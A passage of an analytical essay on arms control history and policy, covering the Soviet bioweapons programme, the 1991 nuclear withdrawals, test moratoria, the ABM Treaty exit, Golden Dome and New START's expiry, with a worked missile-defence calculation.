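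Bureaucratic interest explains more. Leitenberg attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the General Staff and officials of the commission that oversaw the arms industry. Soviet biology lagged far behind the West's, and Zilinskas argues that leading biologists chose to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country. These techniques were new in the early 1970s, which fits when the programme expanded. The same interests would explain why military officials lied to Gorbachev about the programme and advised Yeltsin to keep it.

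This account has its own bias, because most of what outsiders know comes from Biopreparat employees. They lacked the clearance to learn how the top leadership made its decisions, and scientists know most about scientists' own role. Russia still keeps the documents from 1971 secret.

The lack of inspections made cheating much safer, but it does not explain why Soviet leaders wanted the weapons. Tougher American negotiators probably could not have secured inspections, so the realistic alternative to a weak convention in 1972 was probably no convention. Moscow rejected intrusive inspections in other arms talks of the period, and Russia later blocked access to its military sites even after promising to allow it.

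The Soviet programme would therefore probably have grown whatever Nixon did. In Richardson's terms, the Soviet reaction coefficient for this weapon was small and the "grievance", or domestic reasons to arm, was large. US influence came mainly through technical knowledge, which Nixon could not take back once it had spread. Soviet research after 1972 followed lines already visible in the American programme before 1969, and the Soviet Union apparently copied American bomblet designs from reports that the Pentagon had carelessly published.

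### Attempts to add verification

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol, to be added to the convention, that would have required states to declare relevant sites and accept visits to them. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and could expose American defensive research and companies' trade secrets. The negotiations collapsed, and the other members did not set up an inspection system without the United States. The convention itself survived, which fits Keohane's view that a dominant state matters more for creating rules than for keeping them.

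The first American objection had some merit. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a state can clean a plant before visitors arrive. But regular visits would have made a programme with dozens of sites harder to hide, and refusing a visit would have given other governments some reason for suspicion.

In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2025, President Donald Trump proposed that the United States lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. More than a year later, Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, reported that the convention still had no independent inspection body. Any verification system would now also have to cover a wider range of threats. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, includes attacks on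 agriculture and materiel, as well as dangers that AI creates. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on AI's role in making biological weapons as "disconnected from reality".

AI could plausibly help by searching satellite images, purchasing records and scientific papers for signs of a hidden programme. Inspectors would still have to get into the buildings, which was the problem they had in Russia in the 1990s.

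### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

Tactical nuclear weapons are short-range weapons for use on a battlefield or at sea, such as artillery shells, mines and depth charges. They worry many analysts because they are numerous, often small, and might be kept close to the fighting in a war. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would give up most of its tactical nuclear weapons. According to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016), he called Gorbachev beforehand, and Gorbachev called back on 5 October with the Soviet response.

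Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes the pledges. Bush promised to destroy all ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft, destroying some of these naval weapons and storing the others. Gorbachev made similar promises and also pledged to store the warheads of anti-aircraft missiles. Both men took long-range bombers off alert. In January 1992, Yeltsin confirmed the Soviet pledges for Russia and extended some of them.

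The withdrawals were quick. By the spring of 1992, Russia had brought home all the Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in other countries. By July, the United States had removed its own from South Korea, and all but some air-dropped bombs from Europe. By contrast, negotiators had needed about nine years to complete the START treaty on long-range weapons.

Destroying the warheads took much longer. The United States had planned to finish by 1998 but took until 2003. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, think Russia probably finished around 2007. In 2004, Russia declared that the pledges no longer bound it, yet it seems to have kept reducing its stocks. In 2018, its foreign ministry described the pledges as still fully relevant.

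The exact size of the cuts is unknown because neither side had to publish its numbers or admit inspectors. In one set of estimates that Corin reports, the American tactical stockpile fell from 7,165 in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001. The Soviet stockpile fell from between 15,000 and 21,700 to 3,590 in Russian hands. On these figures, the two sides together cut between about 17,000 and 23,600 weapons, a range that comes entirely from the uncertain Soviet starting point. Sokov and Potter give a total of at least 25,000.

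The two governments also disagreed about what they had promised. Americans took "central storage" to mean places far from the ships and aircraft that would carry the weapons. Russians took it to mean any storage site run by the defence ministry's nuclear department, including some at naval bases. In 2007 the general in charge of that department said Russia could put the weapons back on its ships if necessary. In 1991 Gorbachev had proposed negotiating a binding treaty with verification, which might have settled such questions. The Bush administration was not prepared to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed.

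### Would the warheads have gone anyway?

Both countries had reasons to cut regardless of what the other did. The American Joint Staff had already judged nuclear artillery shells troublesome and expensive, and more accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. Corin cites Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, who said in 1999 that the Russian weapons would have become obsolete and been scrapped anyway.

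Soviet leaders also feared losing control of the weapons. Sokov and Potter report that a nationalist movement in Azerbaijan tried to seize nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. The Soviet military had begun moving tactical weapons out of most of the republics before Bush spoke, so he cannot have started the withdrawal. But it still had some to move, and weapons remained in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

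According to the National Security Archive (2016), Bush's initiative took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier. Bush was partly accepting an old Soviet offer once the political risk of doing so had fallen, so it is misleading to describe the initiative simply as an American lead that Moscow followed.

His initiative still probably mattered a lot for the timing. Gorbachev, who was under threat from hardliners, could more easily order deep cuts when the United States was making them too. According to the Center for History and New Media, the CIA estimated in November 1991 that his pledges would destroy almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads, but doubted that he could carry them out. The Soviet Union dissolved three months after Gorbachev's speech, so a treaty negotiation that began that autumn would have needed a new partner almost at once, and several new governments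 would have had nuclear weapons to bargain with. If the initiative prevented even one theft or one new nuclear arsenal, counting warheads understates how much it reduced the danger.

### Nuclear testing

The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing before the United States did. Gorbachev halted Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration continued testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

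In his reply to Bush in October 1991, Gorbachev announced another moratorium on nuclear testing, this one for a year. The Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where 456 tests had taken place, had closed that August. In 1992 the US Congress imposed a moratorium that Bush did not want, and the United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since that September. Russia has not openly tested either. Britain used the American site in Nevada, so it had to stop as well. France held a final series of tests in 1995 and 1996, and China tested until July 1996.

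The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, adopted by the UN that September, bans all nuclear explosions, however small. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, so any one of them can block it. On 13 October 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority for approval. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might one day need to test its weapons to be sure they worked.

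Few nuclear tests followed the Senate's refusal to ratify the treaty. India and Pakistan had tested in May 1998, more than a year before the vote, and only North Korea is known to have tested in this century. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, after the Senate had rejected it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the head of the treaty's organisation counts fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. The practice of not testing mostly did not depend on US ratification, although the treaty's legal force did.

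Russia revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023 and said it was putting itself in the same position as the United States, which had signed but not ratified. The war in Ukraine is a better explanation for the timing than the Senate's vote against the treaty 24 years earlier, although the vote gave Moscow a convenient justification.

On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein's *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025) notes that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests American warheads, and that it constantly does so without nuclear explosions. Some listeners thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clear this up. The US energy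 secretary then said that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Within a week, Vladimir Putin had nonetheless told his officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian tests, which shows that a state can react to an announcement even when its meaning is unclear.

Trump justified the order by saying that Russia and China were already testing, which both deny. American officials have accused China of a secret test in 2020. They suspect that China uses decoupling, which muffles the shock by setting off a device inside a large underground space. In 2026 the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise such tests (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Public evidence does not settle whether the accusation is true, but if it is, China has been exploiting American restraint on a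 small scale.

A full American nuclear test would probably help China more than the United States. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so China has more to learn from each new one. Experts consulted for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up.

At the end of August 2026, the moratoria on nuclear testing were still holding, at least in public. The Korea Times lists 179 parties to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it before it can take effect had not done so, including the United States, Russia and China.

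### What separates returned restraint from exploited restraint

Formal verification doesn't explain why Moscow broke the 1972 convention on a vast scale but largely kept its 1991 pledges, since neither provided for inspections. Visibility does more to explain the record on testing. Other countries' instruments can detect all but the smallest underground explosions, so a government can't test a large weapon without others knowing.

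The Soviet response depended mostly on Soviet interests. By 1991 Soviet leaders saw many of their tactical nuclear weapons as a danger to themselves, and Bush gave them a reason and an occasion to remove them. In 1971 genetic engineering promised a new kind of weapon for Soviet officers and money and influence for Soviet biologists, and Nixon's decision offered neither group anything. Who controlled the weapons also mattered. Gorbachev could announce the nuclear withdrawals on television with his defence ministry's support, but a small, secretive group ran the biological programme and misled even him.

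Later attempts to repeat the 1991 method support the point about interests. Sokov and Potter describe President Barack Obama's proposal in January 2013 that the United States and Russia cut their long-range warheads by about a third through a joint declaration. Russia refused unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons, the American forces that worried it most.

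Jervis's point that a secure state need not match every weapon applies to 1969. The United States could deter a biological attack by other means, so the Soviet expansion did not leave it defenceless. The same reasoning would not apply to a weapon for which the United States had no substitute.

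## Leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and building Golden Dome

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, agreeing to leave themselves almost entirely open to each other's missiles. The treaty banned any defence of a whole country or region against long-range missiles. Each side could have two small sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense*. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site with at most 100 interceptors, the missiles that destroy incoming warheads. The treaty also banned interceptors in space, at sea, in the air and on mobile launchers.

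### Why a shield can invite more weapons

A missile shield too weak to stop an all-out attack might still intercept the few missiles a rival had left after a surprise attack by the shield's owner. A rival that relies on retaliation has to plan for this possibility, even if the owner wants only protection.

Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 90 per cent of them, leaving 100. The attacker has 200 interceptors and fires two at each incoming warhead, so its shield can engage 100 warheads. If each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting, two together stop a warhead 75 per cent of the time, and the shield should stop 75 of the 100.

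| Situation | Warheads launched | Stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state launches everything first | 1,000 | 75 | 925 |
| It retaliates after a surprise attack | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| It retaliates after building up to 1,750 warheads | 175 | 75 | 100 |

The general formula for the number that get through is

sN − (I/2) × (1 − (1 − p)²)

where N is the number of warheads, s the share that survives the attack, I the number of interceptors and p the chance that each one hits. It holds as long as enough warheads arrive to use up the interceptors.

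The shield hardly affects a first strike but stops three quarters of the warheads fired in retaliation. To get 100 warheads through again, the state needs 750 more warheads, almost four for each interceptor. It could instead put more of its missiles on submarines or mobile launchers, so that 17.5 per cent survive an attack instead of 10 per cent, or build weapons that the interceptors cannot hit.

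A shield also makes a crisis more dangerous. The Congressional Research Service describes the Russian argument that a state without a shield might feel it had to launch its missiles before losing them. In the example, that state gets 925 warheads through if it launches first and 25 if it waits.

The effect depends heavily on the size of the rival's arsenal. Under the same assumptions, the 44 interceptors the United States now has against long-range missiles would stop about 17 of the 100 surviving warheads. A state with only 50 warheads would have 5 left after the attack, and in this calculation the interceptors would probably stop them all. In practice, the interceptors may all fail together, for instance if none of them can tell a warhead from a decoy.

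Sceptics doubt that limiting missile defences also limited offensive arsenals. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) cites a senior Soviet military official who thought the treaty had allowed Moscow a considerably larger offensive arsenal than it would otherwise have had. On this view, the treaty spared the Soviet Union an expensive contest in a field where the United States had better technology, so it could spend more on offensive missiles. The treaty clearly did not stop the Soviet build-up. Without it, though, American defences would have given Soviet planners a further reason to build offensive missiles, even as Soviet defences left less money to build them. It is hard to know which effect would have been larger.

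### The American exit

The Clinton administration wanted to amend the treaty and stay in it. Its 1999 plan would have put 100 interceptors in Alaska to stop perhaps 20 missiles from a country such as North Korea, and the system might later have grown to 200 or 250. Russia refused. Its officials doubted that North Korea would soon have such missiles, and they thought the United States could easily expand the system once it existed. In September 2000, after interceptors had missed in two of three tests, Clinton left the decision on whether to deploy the system to the next president.

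On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the treaty. In his statement, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, he said that the greatest threats to the United States and Russia now came from terrorists and "rogue states", and that the treaty kept the United States from developing defences against them. Neither the statement nor the formal notice named any of these states. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, named North Korea and Iran in a newspaper article on 14 June 2002, the day after the withdrawal took effect. The Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002) reprints the article, in which he also expressed "full confidence" that leaving would not cause an arms race with Russia.

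The United States may not have needed to leave the treaty. Acton (2021), in *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, notes that it allowed 100 interceptors around missile silos in North Dakota, and argues that these would have worked about as well against North Korea as the 44 in Alaska and California. The argument is good on numbers but weaker on law, because the treaty allowed the site for protecting silos and banned defences of the whole country. Staying in the treaty would also have ruled out joint work with allies and the ship-based interceptors that the navy was already testing.

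Acton harshly criticizes the missile defense system that followed the US withdrawal from the treaty. It hit its target in 11 of 19 tests and failed the only one held at night. No test used a target as fast as a missile flying from North Korea to the mainland United States, or more than one long-range missile at a time.

### The quiet reaction of 2002

Within hours, President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defences (*Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, 2001). He asked for an agreement to cut each side's long-range arsenal to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads. China had sharply opposed an American withdrawal, but RFE/RL (2001) found no official Chinese reaction that day.

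Bush and Putin signed an arms reduction treaty on 24 May 2002, three weeks before the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect. The new treaty committed each country to fewer than 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012 and put no limits on defences. Wolfowitz cited it as evidence that warnings of an arms race were wrong.

Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control specialist, had been among those predicting an international backlash against the withdrawal. In the Carnegie Endowment's *No ABM Treaty, No Missile Defense* (2002), he conceded that the world had gone on "without a hiccup" and tried to explain why. Few governments wanted to quarrel with the United States at the height of its power, especially soon after the September 11 attacks, and Putin had decided that Russia's future lay with the West. But Cirincione thought the deciding factor was that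 no shield existed. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, said the American system existed "in virtual space, not in reality", so there was no need to retaliate.

If Cirincione was right, Russia's calm reaction in 2002 is poor evidence of how it would respond to a missile shield that worked. But it is some evidence that leaving a treaty is not enough on its own to start an arms build-up.

Russia did abandon one agreement, declaring on 14 June 2002 that START II no longer bound it. The treaty, which the two countries had signed in 1993, would have limited each to 3,500 deployed long-range warheads and banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. A silo-based missile with ten warheads is a tempting target because one or two incoming warheads can destroy all ten, so its owner has a reason to fire it early.

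*Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese, 2002) describes the declaration as mostly symbolic, because START II had never entered into force and the new reductions treaty set a lower limit on warheads. Many Russian politicians had disliked START II from the beginning, because Russia relied more than the United States on land-based missiles with several warheads and would have had to replace them with expensive new missiles. They came to see the agreement mainly as a way to save the ABM Treaty. When Russia ratified START II in 2000, it made the agreement conditional on American approval of a package that included clarifications to the ABM Treaty, and said that an American exit from the ABM Treaty would be grounds for leaving START II.

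Still, the new treaty did not replace the lost ban on multiple-warhead missiles, so Russia could keep its old ones for longer and plan new ones. Russia had good financial reasons to do so whatever happened to the ABM Treaty, but it might have accepted the ban in return for something else if there had been no dispute over missile defences.

### Did the exit produce Russia's new weapons?

In his annual address in March 2018, less than three weeks before a presidential election, Putin described Russia's response to the American missile shield. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, he said Russia had worked intensively on new weapons ever since the United States left the treaty. He then presented several of them.

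Avangard is a hypersonic glide vehicle. A rocket carries it up, and it then glides and turns through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. This makes it harder to intercept than an ordinary warhead, which follows a predictable arc. Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a nuclear engine and, in theory, unlimited range. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could carry a large warhead to a coastal city or naval base.

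The glider programme is much older than the 2002 exit, although Acton thinks history appears to support Putin because Russia first tested the glider in about 2004, only two years after the exit. In *Hypersonic Threats*, Dvorkin (2016), a retired Russian major general, traces the programme to a Soviet government order of 9 February 1987 for a project called Albatross. He describes it as a reply to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against a mass Soviet attack. Flight tests reportedly took place in 1991 and 1992, and again in 2001 and 2004.

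CSIS, a Washington research centre, reports that work on the glider stopped at about the time the Soviet Union broke up and resumed in the mid-1990s. The treaty was still in force then, so Russia cannot have revived the glider in response to the American withdrawal, though it may have been hedging against an American missile shield.

There is better evidence that the exit sped up the work. The Jamestown Foundation's *Complexities and Challenges of Russia’s Avangard Hypersonic Glide Reentry Vehicle* notes that Putin visited the manufacturer in December 2002, six months after the exit, and that a prototype apparently flew in February 2004. The Moscow Times (2020) dates serious new investment to that year. The Russian government also had much more money by then than in the 1990s, so some of the increase might have happened without the exit. In December 2019, Russia's defence ministry announced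 that Avangard had entered service, seventeen years after the exit and nearly thirty-three after the Soviet order.

Russia had little military need for Avangard. Dvorkin judged that American defences could stop only single missiles or small groups and did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, which agrees with what Putin said in 2001. The Moscow Times called Avangard a "boutique capability" with very little effect on the balance between the two arsenals. Russian planners may have feared a much larger shield later on. *Responding to Troubling Trends in Russia's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Brookes, 2021) adds prestige abroad and political support at home as likely motives.

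The origins of Poseidon and Burevestnik are harder to date, so the case that they were a response to missile defence rests on their capabilities. Both would bypass a shield built to stop warheads falling from space, which is consistent with Putin's explanation. Other weapons in the same speech fit that explanation less well. The Kinzhal, an air-launched missile, has a total range of about 2,000 kilometres and threatens ships and regional targets. The Sarmat, a heavy long-range missile, replaces an ageing Soviet one that Russia would have had to replace anyway. However, the Sarmat can reportedly fly over the South Pole and avoid the defences in Alaska and California, which suggests that its designers had the shield partly in mind.

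The American exit from the treaty probably brought money and urgency to a project that Moscow had started in response to an earlier American decision. This supports a version of the action-reaction account in which Moscow responded to American plans for a missile shield whether or not a treaty was in force, but it weakens the narrower claim that leaving the treaty caused the new weapons.

Americans then used those weapons to argue for more defences. Brookes lists the new Russian systems and recommends that the United States make missile defence a priority, including defences against hypersonic weapons. He also cites General John Hyten's warning that a hypersonic weapon might arrive in 15 minutes, half the time a Russian long-range missile takes. If that is right, leaders would have less time to check whether an alarm was false. The shorter warning time may matter more for catastrophic risk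 than the small number of gliders.

### China's multiple warheads and gliders

China was never a party to the ABM Treaty, but it benefited because the treaty limited American defences against its small arsenal. The worked example suggests that China had more to fear from 44 interceptors than Russia did. Before the exit, Russian officials warned that American defences could lead China to expand its forces and that other countries might then respond to China. These officials had an interest in saying so because they wanted to keep the treaty, but they spoke before the exit, unlike Putin in 2018.

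By 2021 China had put multiple warheads on some of its long-range missiles. That summer it twice tested a weapon that goes into orbit and then releases a glider. Such a weapon could approach the United States from unexpected directions. Acton cites the American general then responsible for defending North America, who argued in 2020 that China wanted the weapons that survived an American first strike to be able to get through US defences. This is the same problem as in the worked example, although the general was judging China's motives from the outside.

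The timing of China's glider tests is weaker evidence that they were a response to the American exit. Dvorkin counts six tests in just under two years, beginning in 2014, twelve years after the exit. China could plausibly have designed a new weapon in response in that time, but many other causes are also possible. The United States started developing its own long-range glider in 2003 and flew it in 2010 and 2011, so China may have been keeping up with American offensive technology. The Chinese glider can also reportedly carry conventional warheads, which would make it useful in a regional war with no American missile shield involved.

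The US exit from the treaty explains China's multiple-warhead missiles somewhat better, because putting several warheads on each missile is a cheap way to get more of them past a fixed number of interceptors. It also lets a country threaten more targets with each missile, so China would probably have done it anyway if it wanted a larger arsenal for other reasons. American defences gave China a good reason for these choices, but the public evidence does not establish that they were the main reason.

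### Golden Dome

For more than two decades, American governments said that their missile defences were meant to stop small attacks, and that they would deter Russia and China by threatening to retaliate. President Donald Trump's executive order of 27 January 2025 dropped that limit, calling for a defence against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland", including attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The administration later renamed the project from Iron Dome for America to Golden Dome.

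The order's most ambitious part is a plan to put interceptors in orbit to hit missiles in the boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, while their engines are burning. At that point a missile is easy to see and has not yet released its warheads and decoys. But an interceptor in low orbit moves constantly, so it is near any given launch site only a small part of the time.

*Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), estimates that a system broadly matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space*, CBO assumed 7,800 orbiting interceptors so that 20 would always be within range, enough to fire two at each of 10 missiles. Air resistance would bring each interceptor down after about five years, so the United States would have to launch roughly 30,000 over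 the 20 years. The interceptors account for $743 billion of the total.

On these figures, the space layer needs about 780 more satellites for each additional missile it must handle at once. Those satellites cost $17 billion before any replacements, far more than a long-range missile. McNamara faced the same problem in the 1960s. The cheaper launches SpaceX hopes to provide would not solve it, because CBO already assumed a low launch price and launches made up less than 5 per cent of the space layer's cost.

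CBO concluded that the system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. Russia and China could each overwhelm it with their existing missiles, though CBO thought they might build more to make sure they keep that ability. Smaller adversaries might also add missiles or find better ways to get past the interceptors.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years and says CBO is "not estimating what I'm building". Part of the gap arises because CBO's estimate covers a longer period, and some interceptors may be funded elsewhere in the defence budget. Most of it is probably because Guetlein's system is smaller than the one CBO priced. A CBO official said in August 2026 that the Pentagon had refused requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).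 The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has priced different versions at $252 billion to $3.6 trillion.

Supporters have a reasonable case for better defences against North Korea. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* cites an American intelligence projection that North Korea will have 50 long-range missiles by 2035. At two per missile, the current 44 interceptors could engage only 22. The paper also points out that missile defences have saved lives in the Middle East. The Arms Control Association's *Dome of Delusion* replies that those systems protected particular sites from slower, shorter-range missiles, and that defending a whole continent is a very different problem.

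A partial shield could also help against a limited attack by a major power. A government considering firing a few missiles to frighten Washington into backing down could no longer count on any of them getting through. It might then decide against the attack, or fire many more.

Russia and China condemned the project in a joint statement in May 2025, calling it deeply destabilising. Both governments would probably object to any American shield, so the statement is weak evidence of what they will build. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Golden Dome and a New Kind of Nuclear Arms Race* predicts that China will plan for something between a bad and a worst case, because weapons take years to develop and the shield's final size is unknown. It adds that large American spending could strengthen Chinese officials who want a bigger arsenal, even if nobody in Beijing expects the shield to work.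 China's build-up was well under way before Trump's order, but Golden Dome could extend it.

China could also attack the shield. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* notes that orbiting interceptors would pass over US adversaries about every ninety minutes on predictable paths. Russia and China have both demonstrated ways to destroy or jam satellites. In a crisis, this vulnerability would give each side a reason to act early in space, and the United States might take an attack on its interceptors as the start of a nuclear strike.

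### The programme in late 2026

In September 2026 Guetlein described a narrower aim than the executive order's. The first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing systems to defend against rogue-state attacks and against "coercive decapitation", meaning a surprise strike on the country's leaders. A second stage with new technology is due by 2035.

Protecting leaders is less threatening to a rival than protecting cities, because it mainly preserves the ability to retaliate. The 1972 treaty allowed defences around a capital for much the same reason. If Golden Dome stopped at its first stage, Russia would have little new to fear. But the Pentagon is still developing the orbital interceptors. Twelve companies had passed ground tests by August 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* reports that flight tests will start in 2027,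 with a final test in 2029 and possible purchases from 2030.

Funding is the more immediate problem. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion, most of the programme's 2027 funding, through a separate one-off bill that the Senate majority leader thinks is unlikely to pass. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that senators drafting the regular defence budget want to add $9.4 billion instead and require an independent cost estimate. The programme's deputy director said in November that work was on schedule. *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) lists the programme's association with Trump, its expected cost and partisan disputes among the threats to its survival.

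Foreign planners have to act before they know how Golden Dome will turn out. A weapon meant to get past the 2035 system needs funding now, and a government that has paid for most of it may well finish it even if a later president cancels Golden Dome. The Soviet Union ordered its glider in 1987 to get past a missile defense system that the United States never built, and Russia put the glider into service anyway.

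## The end of New START and China's nuclear build-up

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to its numerical limits for another year, but the Trump administration did not accept the offer and called for a new agreement that would include China. China had nearly tripled its nuclear stockpile since 2020, while the treaty was still in force.

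### What New START limited

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, in April 2010. It allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 strategic, or long-range, warheads on at most 700 missiles and bombers. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, so neither could keep hundreds of spare launchers ready to load. The treaty did not limit short-range nuclear weapons, warheads in storage or missile defences.

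New START was the first treaty that let inspectors directly count the warheads on a missile, as Liang and Kimball explain in *New START on the Brink* (2026). Inspectors arrived at short notice and could require their hosts to show how many warheads a particular missile carried. The treaty counted bombers more crudely, treating each as one warhead however many weapons it could carry.

Before the pandemic there were eighteen inspections a year, according to *Nukes Without Limits?*, by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The rules were detailed enough to limit each team to two rolls of adhesive tape. Between visits the two governments sent each other data on the number and status of their weapons, and met at least twice a year to settle disputes. Each also promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to monitor it.

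Losing the inspections could lead to more weapons, according to Michael Elliott, who represented the US military's Joint Chiefs of Staff in the negotiations. He told CFR that intelligence estimates become less precise without inspections, and cautious commanders then "probably ask for more stuff". Suppose Russia has 1,550 deployed warheads, but without inspections American analysts can say only that it has between 1,400 and 1,900. A commander who plans for 1,900 would be preparing for 350 more warheads than Russia has.

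### How the limits came apart

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of medium range, ended before New START did. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied the accusation, and Trump withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that debris found in Ukraine has since confirmed that Russia fired this missile in the war.

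Russia built the missile while the United States was still in the INF Treaty, so the American exit cannot explain it. But the exit removed the legal ban on building more such missiles and freed the United States to deploy its own in Europe or Asia.

New START nearly lapsed in 2021. The first Trump administration wanted China to join the negotiations, and late in 2020 it offered Russia a short extension on terms that Moscow rejected. President Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin then extended the treaty for five years, two days before it was due to expire. The treaty allowed only one extension.

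The United States and Russia had stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. According to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data. Putin said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. The United States responded by withholding its own data.

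Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits, and it seems to have largely done so. Its last official declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads. The US State Department later concluded that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but had not exceeded it on a large scale.

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections. It also required that Washington not upset the existing balance, particularly by building up missile defences, according to Fakti.bg's summary of a Reuters report. Trump said the idea sounded good, but in January 2026 he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires."

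*New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally answered Putin's offer before the treaty expired. Negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement, but neither president had approved one by then. Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, later rejected Putin's offer and called New START a "bad deal".

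The American complaints had some merit. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, objected that New START ignored both Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. Putin's offer would have fixed neither problem, and his condition could have given Russia a reason to withdraw over Golden Dome. But accepting would probably have constrained the United States little, since it had no announced plan to exceed the limits within the year.

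New START would have ended in February 2026 under any American president. A different president might have accepted informal, unverified limits for one year, or started work on a successor earlier, but Russia's demands over Ukraine would have made a full replacement hard for anyone to negotiate. The American decision to examine is therefore the fairly narrow one to decline those limits and insist on talks with China.

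### How quickly each side could add warheads

Neither the United States nor Russia needs new missiles to exceed the old limits. Many of their existing missiles carry fewer warheads than they have room for, because both sides removed some to comply with the treaty. Putting stored warheads back is called uploading. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how many warheads each side could upload.

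| Force | United States could add | Russia could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons | Hundreds | Days or weeks |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 at most | 200–300 | Months |
| Land-based missiles | About 400 | About 400 | Probably years |

The realistic number of warheads on American submarines is lower than the maximum because a submarine whose missiles all carry eight warheads cannot fire just one or two warheads at a target. The submarines also have to return to port in rotation to take on more warheads. About half of the 400 American land-based missiles could carry three warheads instead of one.

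Bombers are the fastest to load, but New START hardly limited their loads because it counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it carried. Loading them would also increase the risk of accidents and theft, and the United States has kept its bomber weapons in storage since 1992. The treaty's expiry matters mainly for missiles. Realistic estimates are that the United States could add 800 to 900 warheads to its missiles and Russia 600 to 700.

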